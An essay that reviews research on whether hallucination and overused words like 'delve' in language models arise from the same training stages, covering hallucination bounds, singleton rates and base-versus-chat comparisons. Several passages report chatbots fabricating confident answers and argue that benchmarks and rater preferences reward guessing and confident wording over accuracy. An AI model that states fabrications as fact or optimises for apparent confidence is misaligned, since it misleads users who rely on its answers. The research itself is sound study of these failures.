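# Do Hallucination and Unintended Style in Language Models Come from the Same Training Causes?

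## How language models are trained, and what the two failures are

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek produce their answers by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. These answers have two well-known faults. Some state falsehoods in a confident tone, which researchers call hallucination. They also tend to share a style that nobody asked for, with favourite words, stock openers, and headings and bold type where a person would have written a plain paragraph. Both faults arise in the making of the model, but it is far from obvious that they arise in the same way.

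Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show the first failure with a small experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025, they asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered with a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, though the initials don't match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. The real PGGB is the Production Guild of Great Britain, and a chatbot without that information could have answered "I don't know" or asked for context.

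The standard example of the second failure, unintended style, is the word "delve". In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analyzed 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and compared each word's frequency in 2024 with the frequency expected from its trend in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected, and "underscores" nearly 14 times. The excess words in 2024 were almost all style words, whereas those during the pandemic were content words such as "remdesivir". Kobak and colleagues conclude that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts were processed with a language model. Their method cannot distinguish scientists who used a chatbot from those who had picked up chatbot vocabulary, and word counts in journals don't show which part of training caused models to overuse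 these words.

DeepSeek's answer about PGGB began "Of course!", so it may well contain both a hallucination and an unintended habit of style. These are different kinds of failure and need different evidence. Anyone with a reliable source can show from a single answer that an expansion of PGGB is false. "Of course!" is ordinary English, so showing that a model overuses it requires counting it across many of the model's answers and comparing that with a count across human ones.

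A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). If the thing named does not exist, like Claude's investment fund or a made-up citation, the hallucination is usually called a fabrication. Much of the literature defines hallucination more broadly. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts (Edison invented the telephone), from faithfulness hallucinations, in which the output departs from the user's instruction or a supplied document, or contradicts itself, as when a model correctly reaches 2x = 8 but concludes that x = 3. The question of shared causes mostly concerns factuality hallucinations.

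A stylistic artefact is an unintended feature of wording or layout that appears far more often in a model's output than in comparable human text. Some of the evidence that such features are unintended comes from system prompts, the instructions a company places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* includes instructions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models, to avoid over-formatting their answers with bold type and headers. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an instruction to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". A company that writes such instructions presumably did not train for these habits on purpose.

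### The training stages and what each one optimises

Training adjusts the network's billions of parameters to raise or lower a score. Different stages of training use different scores.

Pretraining comes first and uses a very large body of text. The model factors the probability of a whole text into a product of next-token probabilities,

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x. Each token therefore adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Take an invented sentence, "Ana Ruiz was born on 4 March", and treat the date as a single token. Suppose that the model gives "born" a probability of 0.8 and "on" a probability of 0.9 and, having no earlier text about Ana Ruiz to draw on, gives every day of the year 1/365. In natural logarithms the three tokens cost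 0.22, 0.11 and 5.90. About 95% of the loss on these tokens sits in the date. Further training can shave the cost of "born" and "on", because countless other sentences follow the same pattern, whereas only text about Ana Ruiz herself can help with her birthday.

This sum would be the same if the sentence had misprinted the date, because the loss measures only agreement with the text, and pretraining text has no true/false labels, as OpenAI points out. A model that samples its words from these probabilities will write a grammatical sentence with the wrong birthday 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a lower bound on hallucination.

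Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and so may continue a question without answering it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example prompts with good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of how to tell which texts a model has trained on, describes this stage as ordinary next-token prediction on such pairs, and counts 939,344 prompts in the released collection for one open model, OLMo 2. Because the loss is the same as in pretraining, the model imitates the style of the responses as well as their content. A "Certainly!" at the start of a response counts towards the loss just as the token carrying the answer does. *OLMo-Detect* also lists well-formatted responses among the aims of SFT, so some formatting is intended, and only formatting beyond that is an artefact.

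Preference training uses people's judgements of answers instead of examples to imitate. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. In the usual formulation, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score, so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. Both methods optimise for raters' approval, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the quality the developer wants. A rater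 who has no time to look up a claim has to choose on other grounds, which may include confident wording.

For tasks whose answers can be checked, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule replaces the reward model and checks each answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of energy use in training, describes a generator that produces attempts and a trainer that updates the model's parameters on them. The developers discard prompts that the model already solves too often, because it learns little from them. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes that the method remains largely confined to formal domains. This stage is a useful contrast with RLHF because a rule that checks only the final answer does not directly reward or penalize the prose around it, though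 the prose may still change.

The last step, selection by evaluation, is easy to overlook because it changes no parameters. Developers run candidate models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and keep the ones that score well. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers in effect optimise these scores throughout development when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. If a benchmark is biased, developers keep the versions of the model that happen to suit the bias.

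Actual pipelines are more complicated than this sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a more recent open model family, describes base training in three stages: pretraining, midtraining and an extension to long documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning and reinforcement learning are then run separately for a reasoning version and a chat version. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the chat version also goes through the reasoning version's SFT stage, because this improved its mathematics and code. The developers also generated synthetic data for both SFT and preference tuning. This makes it harder to tell when a habit began, because a turn of phrase that enters at SFT may have begun in the post-training of whichever model wrote the examples.

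### Fluency, accuracy and style are separate measurements

Fluency is the degree to which a text reads as well-formed, natural language. Researchers can measure it by counting grammatical errors or asking readers how easily the text reads, without checking any claims. Factual accuracy is the share of questions with a checkable answer that a model gets right. It should be reported with the share the model gets wrong and the share on which it abstains, or declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The older model was slightly more accurate but hallucinated nearly three times as often, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates.

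The PGGB answers contain no grammatical errors, which shows that a model can write fluently and still be inaccurate. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a review, cites a comparison in which medical abstracts from ChatGPT were more readable than the originals but worse in overall quality, which covers more than accuracy. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Tom Juzek remarks that people used to infer quality of content from quality of form too quickly, and that ChatGPT "broke that".

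Style needs its own measurement, separate from fluency. "Delves" is not an error, so a text can pass any test of fluency and still use the word at 28 times its frequency in a human baseline. A finding that a stage of training improved fluency therefore doesn't show how that stage affected stylistic artefacts or factual accuracy.

### What "shared cause" can mean

The claim that the two failures have the same cause can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

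People who say the two failures share a cause may mean that both enter at the same stage of training. This claim is the easiest to check but the least informative, because two failures can enter at the same stage for different reasons. Suppose both appear during SFT. One batch of examples might have taught the model to answer questions beyond its knowledge, while another taught it to open with "Certainly!" Deleting one batch would not fix the failure caused by the other.

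The claim that hallucination and unintended style share a cause may mean that the same mechanism produces both, and the usual candidate is the optimisation of an imperfect proxy. That description fits almost any defect of a trained model, since even next-token prediction is an imperfect proxy for truth, so the claim has content only if the same proxy, with the same bias, drives both failures. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models learn to maximise perceived confidence and fluency, which correlate with reward, sacrificing factual accuracy. If so, a single pressure produces both confident guesses and polished prose. But the argument seems to have a gap, because the paper treats benchmarks and reward models together, as incentives that punish abstention. A benchmark that compares answers with a key rewards a lucky guess but not its wording. Wording can be rewarded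 only where a human rater or a model does the judging. There may well be two proxies, one that encourages guessing and another that encourages a certain manner.

Or they may mean that both failures depend on the same change inside the network. For example, fine-tuning might strengthen an internal pattern that corresponds to a confident expert's voice, and both the unwarranted answer and the inflated vocabulary might depend on that pattern. This could be true even if the training examples that strengthened the pattern had no visible connection to facts.

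The test for all three is whether an intervention that changes one failure also changes the other. If a developer changes a reward and both false statements and overused words become rarer, that is evidence of a shared cause at that stage. If only the false statements become rarer, the two failures are separable at that stage, though they may not be at others. Training a model to give shorter answers will reduce the number of false claims and bullet points per answer just because there is less text, so the comparison has to use rates per claim and per thousand words. A system prompt that forbids "genuinely" reveals little about training even if it works, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. The most common difficulty is that researchers measure only one of the failures. Kalai and colleagues, for example, graded facts but did not count openers, while Kobak and colleagues counted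 words in abstracts without checking whether the abstracts were true.

The kinds of evidence differ in how close they come to this test. A theorem can show that certain errors must follow from an objective under stated assumptions, but not that real training meets those assumptions. Comparing a model before and after post-training can show that a change arose in that interval, but not which ingredient caused it. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found no evidence that architecture, algorithms or training data explained the overused words, and it describes its comparison of models as "consistent with" a role for RLHF, which is the most that such a comparison can support. Studies of raters and reward models show which responses raters choose and reward models score highly, but leave open whether training on those preferences produced the behaviour. Experiments that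 change only the fine-tuning data or the reward can establish a cause, at least for the models and scales tested. An audit of benchmarks can establish what a scoring rule rewards, but not whether any developer's choices followed it. Work on a network's internals can find a component on which a behaviour depends, but cannot tell when the component took on that role without snapshots from successive stages of training. Developers' own reports cover the systems that people use, but outsiders can seldom check them because they draw on data that nobody else has.

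## What theory predicts about facts and style after pretraining

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can predict text as well as its data allow and still state falsehoods, which generalizes the point about Ana Ruiz's birthday. Their theorem holds for language models of any architecture. It assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, so false training text cannot explain the errors it predicts. The proof compares generating text with a task that looks easier, telling valid texts from false ones. A model that would do badly at telling them apart must also do badly at generating text.

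### Generating text and recognising valid text

A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts, V, and errors, E. The set excludes gibberish, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The probability of a text x is p(x) in the population from which the training data are sampled, and p̂(x) under the model. That population contains no errors, so p(E) = 0. The model's error rate is p̂(E), the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error.

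Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts sampled from p and half are errors picked at random from E. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Nobody needs to build a classifier for this, because the language model can serve as one: accept a text if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of items that this rule labels wrongly. The theorem is

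error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. This ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts that the rule accepts, p̂ is the model's distribution, and p is the population's.

The proof treats the rule's two possible mistakes separately. Suppose the rule accepts a false text. That text has a 1/(2|E|) chance of being the test item, so accepting it adds that amount to the misclassification rate. But the model gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, so the text adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate.

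The other possible mistake is to reject a valid text. Let B be the set of all texts at or below the threshold. The population puts probability p(B) on B, all of it on valid texts. Valid texts make up half the test, so these mistakes add p(B)/2 to the misclassification rate. The model puts probability at least p(B) − δ on B. At most |V|/|E| of this is on valid texts, since B contains at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model therefore puts at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

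An invented example shows how tight the bound is. Suppose there are 1,000 people, every text states one person's birthday, and each person appears equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The training data cover 800 of the people, and the model has learned their birthdays. For each of the other 200, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so each of these statements has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000. Used as a classifier, the model accepts the 800 true statements it has learned and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are the 200 true statements it rejects, which make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The model and the population both put 80% of their probability on the accepted statements, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 10% minus 1,000/364,000, or 19.7%. The true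 error rate is 364/365 of 20%, or 19.9%.

### Why training keeps δ small, and which models escape

The bound has force only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues have a short argument that pretraining makes it so. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss changes by

−p(T) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) p̂(T)),

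and the slope of this at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), which is δ apart from its sign. If δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. The argument needs a network flexible enough to imitate this rescaling and training that gets close to a local minimum. Both seem reasonable for large models, though neither is guaranteed.

A model can avoid false statements by always answering "I don't know", by reciting only its training data (if that data is error-free), or by answering from a database of questions and answers and abstaining on everything else. All of these models have a large δ. In the invented example, a model that recites only the 800 birthdays puts all its probability on T, where the population puts 80%, so δ is 0.2 and the bound drops below zero. But this model gives no probability to true texts about the other 200 people, so its cross-entropy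 loss on the population is infinite.

The theorem shows that predicting text well conflicts with never stating falsehoods, but it doesn't show that chatbots must hallucinate. In OpenAI's preprint, Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can raise δ and reduce errors. To explain why hallucinations persist after post-training, they need a separate argument about scoring that rewards guessing.

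Two senses of calibration are easy to confuse here. In the ordinary sense, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. The condition that δ is zero is much weaker, because it compares only two totals at one cut-off. Suppose the model in the example states 400 of the birthdays it has learned 1.5 times as often as it should, and the other 400 half as often. Its probabilities for individual statements are badly wrong, but the total on the accepted statements is still 80%, so δ is still zero.

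The difference matters because an earlier version of the theorem used a stricter sense of calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, average the true probabilities within each group, and measure how far the model is from those averages. If each group contains only statements to which the model gives exactly equal probabilities, the lopsided model has a miscalibration of 0.2, enough to cancel the earlier bound. The newer bound is still 19.7%, and the model's error rate has not changed. The difference also means that poor calibration in the ordinary sense, such as that measured in GPT-4 after reinforcement learning, does not by itself show that δ is large.

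### One-off facts and the singleton rate

The example assumed that the training data lacked a fifth of the facts. A developer cannot look up this share, because the missing facts are not in the data. Kalai and Vempala estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They count the facts that appear exactly once in the data and divide by the number of examples. To see roughly why this works, suppose one training example is removed at random. The rest of the data will lack its fact exactly when that fact appeared only once. The share of such examples, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates how often the next example from the same source would contain a fact that the data lack.

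The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of distinct facts. If 800 of a corpus's 1,000 birthday mentions are about 50 celebrities and the other 200 are about people who appear once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 80% of the people are singletons.

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to prompts and abstentions, which the 2023 version left out. They assume arbitrary facts, meaning that the right answer to each question is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and that the answer to one question gives no clue to another. With at least 99% probability over the facts and the sampling of N training examples,

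error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. Their own gloss is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is a rounded figure. With a billion examples and δ at zero the formula gives 18.9%, and with a million only 7.7%, because the correction for sample size shrinks slowly. They also construct a calibrated model whose error rate, with a billion examples, is at most about 20.0%, so for large corpora the bound cannot be much improved.

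The central step in the proof by Kalai and colleagues is to treat answers missing from the training data as if they were picked at random after training. This is valid because training cannot depend on those answers. The model's rule for accepting and rejecting answers therefore does no better on them, on average, than a coin toss. The misclassification rate is thus at least about half the probability of the missing facts, and doubling this rate gives the bound. The errors fall on facts missing from the data and need not fall on singletons. The model that Kalai and colleagues construct has memorised every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once.

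The original theorem depends on assumptions that real facts don't always meet. Kalai and Vempala's simplest version requires that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper on the same bounds, notes that without the assumption about expected probability, the error term grows with the size of the corpus and eventually makes the bound vacuous. People's habits can also violate the theorem's assumptions. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model may learn to be right about days it has no record of.

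### Why grammar improves and birthdays do not

The general theorem covers any kind of error, including bad spelling, which is how it explains fluent falsehood. A model can tell "Greatings. How kan eye help?" from "Greetings. How can I help?" because the spelling of "greetings" recurs throughout the corpus, and what the model learns from one document applies to the others. Its misclassification rate for spelling is close to zero, and so is the theorem's lower bound on spelling errors. Learning one person's birthday, however, doesn't help the model predict anyone else's. The same training can therefore bring errors of form close to zero while leaving errors about one-off facts near the singleton rate.

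A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it makes the same predictions after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of". The correct completions are "her mind" and "his mind", and Kalai and colleagues prove that the model must get at least half of these completions wrong. A longer context fixes this error without any new information about the woman, but no length of context can supply a date that is missing from the corpus. A false statement also has to be fluent before anyone can mistake it for a fact. Kalai and Vempala remark that trigram models were well calibrated at the token level, yet hallucination was not a major problem for them because they mostly produced gibberish.

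Probabilities that are useful for predicting text can also produce falsehoods when a system uses them to generate text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a system that makes up such sentences will mostly write falsehoods, even though every word is a sensible prediction.

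### How well the account fits real errors

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2023 version on models small enough to control. They took film records from IMDb, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and trained models to predict each item from the one before. They changed how often records repeated in samples of 10,000 to vary the share of facts that appeared only once from 0% to 100%. As that share grew, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

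That is the predicted direction, but only half the size predicted when miscalibration is negligible. Miscalibration was not negligible. It rose with the share of one-off facts, and the theorem subtracts it when calculating the bound. Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide to the direction of effects because the exact coefficients varied with the model and the data. They found the same direction when they fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language models, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Because these runs used fine-tuning and artificial text, they support the mechanism but don't measure how much it contributes to hallucination in a large base model. The test is also not fully independent, since Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the journal lists reviewers with the same initials and affiliations as the two theorists.

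The singleton rate does not explain why models make up references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors, publishers and indexes repeat real references many times, so their singleton rate should be low, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical necessity to hallucinate them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models may be to blame, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is consistent with the general theorem, since a model that stores titles badly will also misclassify them, but "poor model" could explain almost any error on a repeated fact.

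The diagnosis is more convincing when changing the model removes the error, as in an example from OpenAI's preprint. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which is a bad representation for counting letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and reliably gets the correct answer, 1.

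Models also make errors when they have the facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described a scientist in terms that fitted two candidates, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which scientist it was. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates between 2.50% and 37.23% over 2,925 questions. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact alone. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations from pretraining. For example, a model may answer "Einstein" even when told that the physicist did not formulate special relativity.

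The experiment had chatbots choose between two names, so it does not test a theorem about base models. It does suggest that the frequency of facts in pretraining matters beyond the rare facts that a model never learned, because common associations can crowd out the right answer. A tendency to fall back on common associations might also favour stock phrases, so it could be a shared cause of hallucination and unintended style, but Hu and colleagues scored answers and did not study wording.

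### What the same argument implies for style

Kalai and colleagues mention politeness, along with grammar and spelling, as a pattern that models can learn, but they prove nothing about overused words. The following is an inference from their argument. If T is instead the set of all texts that contain "delve", and the probability of those texts is multiplied by s, the slope of the loss is again the model's total probability for these texts minus the population's. If the model put "delve" in more texts than people do, lowering the probability of those texts would lower the loss. A base model at a minimum of the loss should therefore use the word about as often as its corpus does. The same reasoning applies within any context the model can recognise, so it should use "delve" in biology abstracts about as often as biologists did.

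If this is right, pretraining encourages hallucination but discourages stylistic artefacts. To match the corpus, a model must give some probability to dates for Ana Ruiz that it cannot check, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. A model that matches the corpus also uses each word as often as the corpus does, so it doesn't overuse any. The bound therefore doesn't explain stylistic artefacts, and the training pressure behind it should reduce them.

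The inference about style is weaker than the theorem about facts in one respect. Training measures how well a network predicts the next word of human text, so the network can easily correct a word's probability in that setting. In a long answer, however, the model continues from its own words, and small deviations might build up. Whether base models match human word frequencies therefore has to be measured.

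Overuse could still arise in other ways, such as a change in what people ask for. Suppose a word occurs 50 times per million words in explanatory prose and twice per million elsewhere, and explanatory prose makes up 4% of the corpus. The corpus average is then about 4 per million. A model that writes only explanations and matches human usage will use the word 50 times per million, nearly 13 times the average. Strictly speaking, this is not an artefact, since comparable human text has the same rate. A change in requests is also unlikely to explain much of the excess of "delves" in biomedical abstracts, because Kobak and colleagues compared abstracts with other abstracts.

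Sampling settings can make a model overuse a phrase even when it has learned the right frequencies, but they barely affect errors about facts it hasn't learned. Developers often sample at a "temperature" below 1, which raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results. If one opening phrase has a 40% chance and three alternatives have 20% each, the first appears 57% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and every time at zero. If a model hasn't learned someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates equal probability, they stay equally likely at any temperature above zero, and at zero the model always gives the same date. Either way, the answer has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

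The remaining possible source of unintended style is later training. Supervised fine-tuning should teach the model to use words about as often as the example answers do, so if their writers used "delve" often, the model should too. In reinforcement learning, the score itself does not keep a word at its frequency in human writing. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits the drift but does not prevent it.

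### A proved trade-off between errors and range

Another line of work comes closest to a theorem linking hallucination with sameness of output. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a game between an adversary and a generator. The adversary picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a list of candidates that may be infinite, and reveals its strings one by one. After each, the generator must produce a new string. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is valid and new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a successful generator exists for every such list. This was a surprise because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that for many lists no method can identify the language the adversary picked.

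The generator succeeds by choosing its strings cautiously. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how it keeps a chain of candidate languages that fit all the strings seen so far, each contained in the one before, and picks its next string from the smallest candidate it has reached. Eventually the chain includes the true language, and every later candidate is a subset of it, so any string from those candidates belongs to the true language. But those candidates may cover only part of the true language.

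For example, suppose the true language is either all the positive whole numbers, or all the even ones plus the odd ones up to some limit, and the largest odd number seen so far is 99. The limit may be 99, which would make 101 invalid, and seeing more even numbers can't settle the question. A cautious generator that produces only even numbers, and odd numbers below 99, never makes a mistake. But if the true language is all the positive whole numbers, it never produces an odd number larger than those it has seen. A bolder generator that tries 101 can cover more of the language but risks an error.

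Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this loss of range is necessary, according to Charikar and Pabbaraju's *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas took up the question in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), and *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) credits the follow-up work with settling it for a large family of language models. According to OpenAI's preprint, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid output or suffer mode collapse, meaning that it fails to produce the full range of valid output. The model that always outputs "I don't know" is an extreme case, because it escapes the bound on errors by producing almost none of that range.

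This does not prove that hallucination and overused words have a common cause. Under the trade-off, getting rid of one failure means having more of the other, whereas a shared cause would normally make them rise together. The trade-off also concerns which strings a generator can produce, not how often it produces them, so a chatbot that overuses "delve" but can still write every valid sentence has lost no range in this sense. The results describe what happens in the limit against an adversary. They don't give rates for a finite corpus or show which phrases a collapsed model would favour.

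The trade-off suggests that a method that reduces hallucination by concentrating the model on safe output may also make that output more repetitive. Miao and Kearns tried a method of this kind, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of fine-tuning a small T5 model. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on prompted questions stayed about the same, whereas it improved slowly under ordinary training. They think hallucination fell because probability shifted towards statements the model was already confident in.

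The result depends on the architecture. GPT-2, a decoder-only model like most current chatbots, hallucinated more after late repetition, and repetition at the start of training reduced its hallucinations by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts unprompted, though they don't report this effect in their own experiments. They compare this risk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one feature inside the network.

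## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

If words appear about as often in a base model's output as in its training corpus, overuse should be rare in base models and common in the chatbots developers make from them. Researchers can check this when a developer has released both the base model and the post-trained version. They can compare false statements the same way, though none of the studies below measured overused words and false statements in the same answers.

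### Overused words

To choose which words to count, Juzek and Ward searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and stopped when they had 50 others. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 papers from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. Four of these "focal words" are forms of "delve", because each inflected form counts as a separate word. Others include "underscores", "boasts" and "intricate", the last of which rose from 6 to 44 occurrences per million words in PubMed.

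Juzek and Ward found the focal words far less often in scientific preprints, Wikipedia and a large collection of mostly news text than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which suggests that ChatGPT did not simply match its training text. They also looked for evidence that "delve" came from the English of African workers who rated answers for AI companies, and found none in the International Corpus of English, which samples national varieties. But most of those samples contain only about a million words, and "delve" appeared about 0.6 times per million words in the 2020 abstracts, so the corpus gives only a rough measure of how often such a rare word is used.

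These searches also left out the example dialogues that OpenAI used for SFT, which are not public. Despite their negative results, Juzek and Ward suspect that training data and model design affect word choice.

To test whether architecture plays a role, researchers compared Llama 2-Base with Llama 2-Chat, two versions of a Meta model that share an architecture. They measured per-word entropy, which is higher for text the model predicts less well. The base model scored 1.62 on human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's versions. The chat model scored 1.05 and 0.89, so it predicted ChatGPT's prose better than human prose. Architecture cannot explain this difference between the models, since they share it. But the comparison does not isolate the 21 words studied, because ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in other ways. It also cannot separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, because the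 chat model had gone through both.

Juzek and Ward (2025) later counted the words directly in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They split 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in half and had Llama 3.2-3B Base and its post-trained version, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, continue each first half. The verb "underscore" went from 4.3 occurrences per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the Instruct model's, and "nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

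This is good evidence that much of the overuse arises after pretraining, because the human text used for comparison comes from the same abstracts. The percentages for individual words are less reliable. A rate of 0.6 per million in a sample of 2.3 million words is one or two occurrences, and the list of largest increases includes "radar" and "theanine", which probably reflect the topics of a few abstracts.

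Juzek and Ward attribute the shift mainly to learning from human preferences, which for Llama 3 meant direct preference optimisation (DPO). The Instruct model had also gone through instruction tuning, tool-use training and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overuse, but that may only be because nobody has looked. Instruction tuning could pass on any overuse in its example answers.

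Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer the focal words. In the earlier study, 201 participants in India chose between abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without them. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without focal words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). They clearly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they recognised it as a sign of ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward also suspect that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words made some abstracts worse.

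For the follow-up, Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, so that they didn't have to force words into the text. They discarded any abstracts that contained "delve" or other notorious words, then built 30 pairs of similar length, in which one abstract had many of the words that Instruct favours and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them in Africa, and excluded nearly half for failing attention checks, rushing or leaving too many items unrated. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time (p < 0.01).

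The preference is small and doesn't cover every overused word. According to the Reuters Institute, participants tended not to prefer texts with "delve" or "nuanced", although "nuanced" had the largest increase of any word between Llama Base and Llama Instruct. Raters who worked before these words became known as signs of AI writing may have reacted differently. The experiment also didn't train a model, so it doesn't show whether training can amplify a 52 to 48 preference into a change this large.

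### Grammar and figures of speech

Post-training also seems to change grammar, which raters are less likely to notice than a showy word. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues gave models 500 words of human text, had them write the next 500, and measured 66 linguistic features. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("The committee approved the plan, *citing its low cost*") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations ("the implementation of the plan" for "implementing the plan") 1.5 to 2 times as often. Llama base models came closer to human text than their instruction-tuned versions did. A classifier choosing between seven possible sources for each text, a person or one of six models, was right 66% of the time, against 14% by chance.

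*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that almost every model overuses the same two features in almost every kind of writing. The exception was Qwen, a family of Chinese models, when it wrote fiction. Other habits, such as split infinitives in academic prose, depended on the genre. Overuse of the two features is therefore unlikely to come from one company's training recipe, but the finding doesn't show which stage of training causes it.

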